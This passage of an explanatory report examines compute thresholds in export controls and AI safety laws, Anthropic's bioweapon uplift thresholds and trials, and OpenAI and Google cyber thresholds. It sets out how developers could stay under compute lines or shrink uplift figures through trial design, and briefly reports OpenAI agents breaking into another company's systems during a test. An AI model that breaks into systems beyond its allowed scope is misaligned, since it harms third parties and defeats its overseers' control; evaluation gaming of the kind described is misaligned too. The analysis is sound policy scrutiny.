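The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The rule of 19 November on renting chips to Chinese companies removed the entry. By then the written licence requirement had stood for 18 months, though officials had told exporters to ignore it. No one ever applied the entry to an export, so there is no record of how its exclusions and counting rules would have worked in practice. They are still evidence of how officials thought a compute limit should work.

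### Compute in AI safety laws

The remaining laws instead use training compute to determine which developers have additional obligations. A model above the threshold can stay on the market.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts it. The Act singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that this can happen before training ends.

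A developer can contest the presumption but must show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The obvious evidence would be benchmark results well below those of the leading models. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and a developer may ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on grounds that include its benchmark results, the types of input it handles and how many businesses use it. The Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models, so the presumption should become easier to rebut as those models improve, unless the Commission uses its power to change the threshold.

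Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, because many developers don't publish their compute, the guidelines provide fallback figures for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for one with high-impact capabilities, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A company that exceeds that figure must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

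California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and gives developers no way to argue that a model above it should be exempt. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's law closely, applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

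| Rule | Compute line | Further condition | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 | 10²⁶ | Weights unpublished, and more compute than matching the best open model would take | Export licence | Removed, never enforced |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer has not rebutted the presumption | Notification, risk assessment and safeguards | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
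| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Published framework and reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Published framework and reports | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

All three laws use compute as a first filter, much as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, to select the developers who must explain how they would recognise a dangerous model. In California, a developer's framework must cover thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories' risk tiers must describe what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model hasn't yet reached. Their frameworks must also name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking the risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility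 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Filtering models by training compute saves work for regulators, who have few staff. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size couldn't test every new model to find the ones that deserved attention.

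### How well compute tracks capability

Compute predicts a model's general ability fairly well and its ability at specific tasks much less well. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by fitting trends to smaller language models and predicting the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a broad set of reasoning tasks, and by about 18 for single tasks. A dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software, is closer to a single task than to a broad average.

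Since late 2024, developers have also improved performance with methods that add little to total training compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. The company reported that this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had needed. The score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 39 to 80 per cent. R1 performed close to the level of OpenAI's o1, but its total compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so it met neither on compute alone.

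A newer model can outperform its predecessor with less training compute. GPT-5 did better on most tests than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that September that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 because it had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning.

None of the rules counts the computing that a model uses after training. When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that the model solved 74 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring method raised it to 93 per cent. The weights and the training compute were the same in all three cases. A user with a large computing budget can therefore get more from a model than its training compute suggests.

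Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Entry 4E091 lasted 22 months. If that rate continued, the abilities that took 10²⁶ operations when the entry began would have taken the following amounts when it ended:

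| Halving time | Compute needed after 22 months |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 14 months | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

In all three cases, a fixed line at 10²⁶ would miss a newly trained model with those abilities. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements behind these gains in 2025 and found that most of the measured progress came from changes that help larger models more, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If they are right, a developer working far below the line catches up more slowly than the table implies.

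General compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Evo 2, a later version of the model that designs genetic sequences, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the six-operations formula, its training used about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold now in law but 22 times the 10²³ that Biden's order set for biological models. A separate threshold for each field can catch such models, but someone has to decide in advance which fields are dangerous.

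The number of models above the thresholds keeps growing. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in late 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released the next month, used about 5 × 10²⁶, five times the US threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, since most leading developers don't disclose their training compute.

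Many of the models over 10²⁵ FLOP will be ordinary commercial products by then, as happened with computers that exceeded the old MTOPS limits. A false alarm burdens the developer less here than under an export control, because the developer has to notify a regulator and manage risks but doesn't lose a sale. It still takes up the time of a small evaluation unit.

### The case for keeping a compute line

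Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main argument for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A model can't be tested for dangerous abilities until it exists, but a regulator that uses planned compute can set security requirements for the weights before they exist. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and rentals. Because compute costs money, the threshold mainly covers companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they too would use it only as a first filter, with safeguards chosen after a closer examination.

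Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to identify dangerous models even as a first step. If governments do use a compute threshold, she recommends updating it as the field changes and using it alongside other measures of risk.

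The R1 case supports Hooker's argument about models that a compute threshold misses. The threshold is useful as a filter only if the models below it are mostly harmless, because they never get the closer examination that Heim and Koessler recommend. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, which partly solves the problem, but someone must first notice the model. California and New York reduce the problem with frameworks that apply to whole companies, so a large developer that has trained one model above the threshold already has staff and procedures for assessing dangerous capabilities when it builds a smaller one. This does not help with a developer whose models are all efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

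A threshold that rises with the largest training run would deal with false alarms. Kumar and Manning also considered one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold makes sense if the concern is new and unfamiliar abilities, but it could leave out a new model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and that model is no safer because a larger one exists. To know whether its model met the threshold, a developer would also need to know how much compute its competitors had used.

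### Avoiding the line

A developer close to the line can stop training early. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls in proportion to compute raised to a power of about 0.05. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would raise the loss by only about half a per cent:

(1.1 ÷ 0.99)^0.05 = 1.005

A developer that keeps a training run just under the compute threshold gives up about as little as a missile maker that stops 10 km short of the range limit. Staying under the threshold is less practical for a company at the frontier, whose runs use several times that much compute. It would have to cut most of its compute, and its competitors might not do the same.

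Developers could also divide training into stages and count only the first, so the laws add the stages together. Entry 4E091 counted pre-training and all later training, California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Adding up the compute is harder when several companies share the work. If three companies in turn each adapt a model using 30 per cent of its original compute, together they nearly double the total. But the EU compares each company's compute with a third of the original, so none of them takes on a developer's duties.

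Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is the hardest method to count. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. The first version of New York's bill, passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Entry 4E091 went further and could add the teacher's compute to the student's. If more than 10 per cent of the student's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the exporter had to count the operations that generated the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to count the teacher's training too.

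For example, suppose a developer trains a student with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them on data from a closed teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ to train. Producing the data takes another 10²⁴. The student's count is then:

(0.5 + 0.01 + 3) × 10²⁶ = 3.5 × 10²⁶

This is well over the threshold, although the student's own training used half the permitted amount. The entry treated all versions of a teacher as one model, so a developer couldn't stay under 10 per cent by drawing data from several slightly different copies.

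But effective distillation can use far less than 10 per cent. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba, with about 32 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 73 per cent of the competition problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved 47 per cent. Alibaba's model had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth as many. A model distilled this way from a closed model would have escaped the 10 per cent rule in 4E091, and the fine-tuning would also fall far short of the EU's one-third test.

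Regulators can instead apply the duties to the teacher model. A developer might keep its largest model in-house and sell only smaller ones distilled from it, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Applying the duties to the teacher helps when one company owns both models. If a company distils a competitor's closed model through its public interface, the competitor's duties don't extend to the student. The company also couldn't calculate the student's full compute count under 4E091, because it wouldn't know how much compute the teacher's training used.

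## Anthropic's weapons thresholds and the measurement of uplift

Training compute is a way to identify models that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic tries to measure that help. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a weapons threshold since September 2023, and the company checks its models against it partly through uplift trials. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A higher threshold now covers help with novel weapons. Anthropic says none of its released models has crossed this higher threshold, but it has been less sure about its recent models.

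### From basic training to novel weapons

The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. In October 2024, Anthropic described the people it worried a model might help, and it has rewritten the thresholds several times since.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
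|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Unchanged | Substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical training, with chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significant help for, say, expert-backed teams, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
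| 3.3 (May 2026) | Unchanged | Ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the May 2026 wording. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and named each threshold after the kind of weapon it covers, "non-novel" or "novel". Anthropic calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on its models.

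Someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known weapon mainly lacks the skill to do it. Experts already know how to make the weapon, so a model could help by explaining what they know. Many people have such degrees, and Anthropic's main concern is that a capable model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage.

For novel weapons, version 3.4 describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, but without any of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if this team could use it to develop the weapon from start to finish. Few groups have such resources, but a novel agent might not appear on any pathogen list, and DNA screening might not recognise it.

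The May 2026 revision of the higher threshold lowered the damage the weapon must be able to do, from far more than COVID-19 caused to about as much. But it raised the ability the model must have, from giving significant help to replacing a specialist. A model that saves an expert team months of work but can't do the specialist's job could have crossed the February threshold if the weapon was destructive enough, but wouldn't cross the current one. Anthropic says the new wording more closely follows the threat it is concerned about.

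### How an uplift trial works

Researchers running an uplift trial recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and decide at random who gets the model and who joins the control group, which has only the internet. They usually switch off the model's safeguards, because a real attacker might find a way around them. Both groups get the same task and the same time. Ideally, graders who don't know which group produced a piece of work then mark it against a fixed scheme, and the researchers divide one average by the other:

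uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the one with the model, and their extra effort would look like uplift. The task can be a written plan, a set of on-screen questions or practical work in a laboratory.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. The card described a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Another group did the same with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

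| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would mean a significant increase in risk, and that 2.8 or less would mean a minimal one. Opus 4's measured uplift was 2.53, but Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points for the scores of both the Opus 4 group and the control group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 50 ÷ 38 = 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 = 6.3. Neither extreme is likely, but the margins are too wide to establish that the true uplift is below 2.8.

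The policy then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied its stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. A follow-up assessment concluded that Opus 4 was below the higher threshold.

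The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting ways around the classifiers. The security measures should stop most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the model's weights, but not a state that targets the company. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also excluded employees with access to the systems that handle the weights from the attackers these measures had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can relax its own standard just before it has to meet it.

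The precautionary rule produces more false alarms, which affect biologists with harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests its Fable 5 model blocked by about 85 per cent in August 2026, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

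### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, in the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

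The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered before the start, was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

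| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

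Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core tasks. The 95 per cent intervals for those rates overlap almost completely, at roughly 3 to 14 per cent and 2 to 13 per cent. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for cell culture comes close.

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and nine successes are too few for a good comparison. With five in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the rate, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated the chance that a trial of this size would detect a real effect:

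| True effect of the models | Share of the model group finishing | Chance of detecting it | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of finishing double | 12% | 36% | 64% |
| Odds of finishing triple | 17% | 73% | 27% |

The trial would therefore probably have missed the effect of models that nearly doubled the share of novices who finished. Among 1,000 determined novices, an effect that size would mean nearly 60 more people who could do all three core tasks.

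Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. People with access to them finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed the step in 21 cases. In a statistical analysis that combined all five tasks, the AI models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

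### Why written and laboratory trials disagree

People who could use Claude Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as the control group on a written plan. In a laboratory, however, people who could use the same model completed the core tasks no more often than those who could not. Computer-based tasks also tend to show large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

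The results differ partly because the trials covered different stages of an attack. Participants in Anthropic's trial planned how to acquire a weapon. In the laboratory trial, the organisers had already bought the materials and equipped the building, and participants never had to combine the steps into one project. Both results could be right if a model helps a great deal with planning but little with handling cells.

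Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the model group rated it above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI models came to see the models as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

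Errors also have different consequences. In a written plan, a wrong detail lowers the score slightly, if the grader notices it. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the internet group but didn't get the right ones any sooner. An expert using the same model would catch more of these mistakes than a novice, who has little chance of spotting them, so a test in which experts write the questions can overstate how much the model would help a novice.

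Elicitation may explain some of the gap. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Better training might have produced better results. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less, so more practice alone might not have helped.

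Developers also release new models faster than researchers can finish laboratory trials. The participants stopped work in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, when Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but it can't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

### What version 3.0 changed

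Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards that a threshold required, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it promised to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without comparable ones, since Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk.

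Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) made this reasoning the basis of the whole policy. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such threats. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter, asking developers to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the weights.

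In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed, but only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have catastrophic risks under control and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed a separate threshold, for automating AI research, so crossing a weapons threshold alone no longer commits the company to any delay. Since April 2026 the policy has said explicitly that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this wise.

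In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how someone could misuse them, how well the safeguards work and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the new threshold for novel weapons. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

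Outside experts must review a report only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Here too, crossing a weapons threshold does not by itself require a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights from the most capable states, might be impossible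 without government help. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that would set off an alarm. Another objection is that every leading developer can use Anthropic's argument about competitors, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic answers that outside bodies should judge every frontier developer's safety case, which no single company can arrange.

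The argument from ambiguity is weaker. The old burden of proof was meant for ambiguous results, and Anthropic says that it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Ambiguity makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, as Anthropic says, but it doesn't explain why the company should be less cautious about its own models. The argument that no single company can put some safeguards in place alone is stronger, though it applies mainly to the higher threshold.

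### The judgements of 2026

Anthropic now routinely treats its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reasons in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that a new model automatically counts as having reached the threshold if it is at least as capable as one that already does. Much as the old computer limits came to cover ordinary machines, the lower threshold therefore no longer distinguishes between leading Claude models, though it still determines which safeguards apply to them.

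The difficult decisions concern the higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is close to the ability described in the February 2026 threshold. A few weeks before this judgment, Anthropic had changed the threshold to require that a model be able to replace rare specialists. The February version also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed it either.

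In September the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and in November about Claude Mythos 5.2. Under the May 2025 rule, such uncertainty could have been enough to trigger the next level of safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such rule, but it requires Anthropic to discuss in its reports whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, Anthropic asked experts to probe the model and ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. It also ran several automated tests for the lower threshold but apparently only one for the higher. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the September decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest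 automated test for the higher threshold that its reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A reassuring result for one model reveals little about its successor if ability jumps, though results do give some warning if models improve gradually. Automated tests that the models already pass can't register further improvement. Trials with people can detect it, but they are slow, and Anthropic has been releasing a new top model every two or three months.

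The safeguards reduce the harm that could follow if Anthropic misjudges a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing biomedical or security research apply for access to Mythos. Like an export licensing authority, the company considers who the customer is and what the work is for. An ordinary user of a misjudged model would still have to get past the classifiers, but a vetted customer with bad intentions or a thief who had stolen the weights would not.

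### Choosing the baseline, the participants and the ratio

Nobody needs to falsify a result to make an uplift figure smaller. The design of the trial gives a developer plenty of room, and an invented example shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose novices score 20 per cent on a task with the tools of 2023, 40 per cent with the free AI models available today and 50 per cent with a new model:

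- Compared with 2023: 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5
- Compared with today: 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25

Measuring each new model against current tools allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, in which increases in risk accumulate from one model to the next. If five successive models each raise scores by a quarter, scores will roughly triple. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy prevented this by measuring each model against what attackers could do with the online resources of 2023. Version 3.4 uses the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons but states no baseline for known ones.

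A baseline from 2023 is also getting harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, and four people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI to study. Even a trial that keeps its control group away from chatbots can't now keep it away from web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

The choice of participants matters just as much. If a model adds 20 percentage points to everyone's score, beginners who go from 10 to 30 per cent show a threefold uplift, while experienced biologists who go from 60 to 80 per cent show an uplift of only 1.3 times. A developer could therefore get a low figure by recruiting people who already knew most of the answers, or by giving participants little time. Version 2.2 assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, whereas participants had 156 hours in the laboratory trial and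 two days in the Opus 4 trial.

Weak elicitation lowers the figure in the same way. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Whether a result reaches the cut-off depends on the difficulty of the task and on how researchers calculate the ratio. In the Opus 4 trial the control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect scores with the model's help would have given an uplift of only 4 (100 ÷ 25), below the 5 that Anthropic associated with a significant increase in risk. A harder task, on which the control group scored 10 per cent, would have allowed an uplift of up to 10. Researchers can also compare odds instead of scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives a headline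 figure of 4.16, which is a ratio of odds, although accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. That result would exceed a cut-off of 4 if researchers compared odds, but not if they compared accuracy.

Hong and colleagues took several precautions against such choices. They registered the main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made this change before learning who had been in which group, so they couldn't have aimed for a particular result. These precautions were more important because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial. A company that tests its own model can adopt the same methods, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require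 them.

Even a well-run trial doesn't show how a score translates into danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at each one from 60 to 75 per cent. The uplift per step is only 1.25 times, but the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6 to 5.6 per cent, about nine times as high. If the attack instead depends mainly on one step that the model can't help with, a plan that scores twice as well may be hardly more dangerous. A developer that sets the cut-off at 2.8, 5 or any other figure has to assume which of these cases is more realistic, and a trial that scores only written plans can't test that assumption.

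## Cyberattack thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with a biological weapon. A model can attack real software on an isolated computer, and a program can check whether it got in, so researchers don't need to recruit novices or find a harmless substitute for a pathogen. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore judge cyber risk largely from benchmarks and laboratory exercises. These tests are quick to run, but they have been becoming too easy for new models within months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems while taking one of the tests.

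### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the rewritten version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The three tracked categories are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself.

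A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the search for flaws that attackers could use in practice. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal". Both levels apply to general-purpose models, unlike Wassenaar's intrusion software entry.

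Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold "extremely high". It also objected to the emphasis on automation, since a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. But it regarded cyber misuse as a fairly low-stakes problem for models that customers use over the internet, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model.

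In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach its High threshold. It cited scores on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High, as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

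### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, has one for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it provides enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do, while Google's refers to expected harm and so comes closer to a risk threshold. Because expected harm depends partly on defences, the same model could be above Google's level this year and below it in two years if defenders improve. Google's level therefore follows the real danger more closely, but it is harder to test for because no benchmark measures the world's defences.

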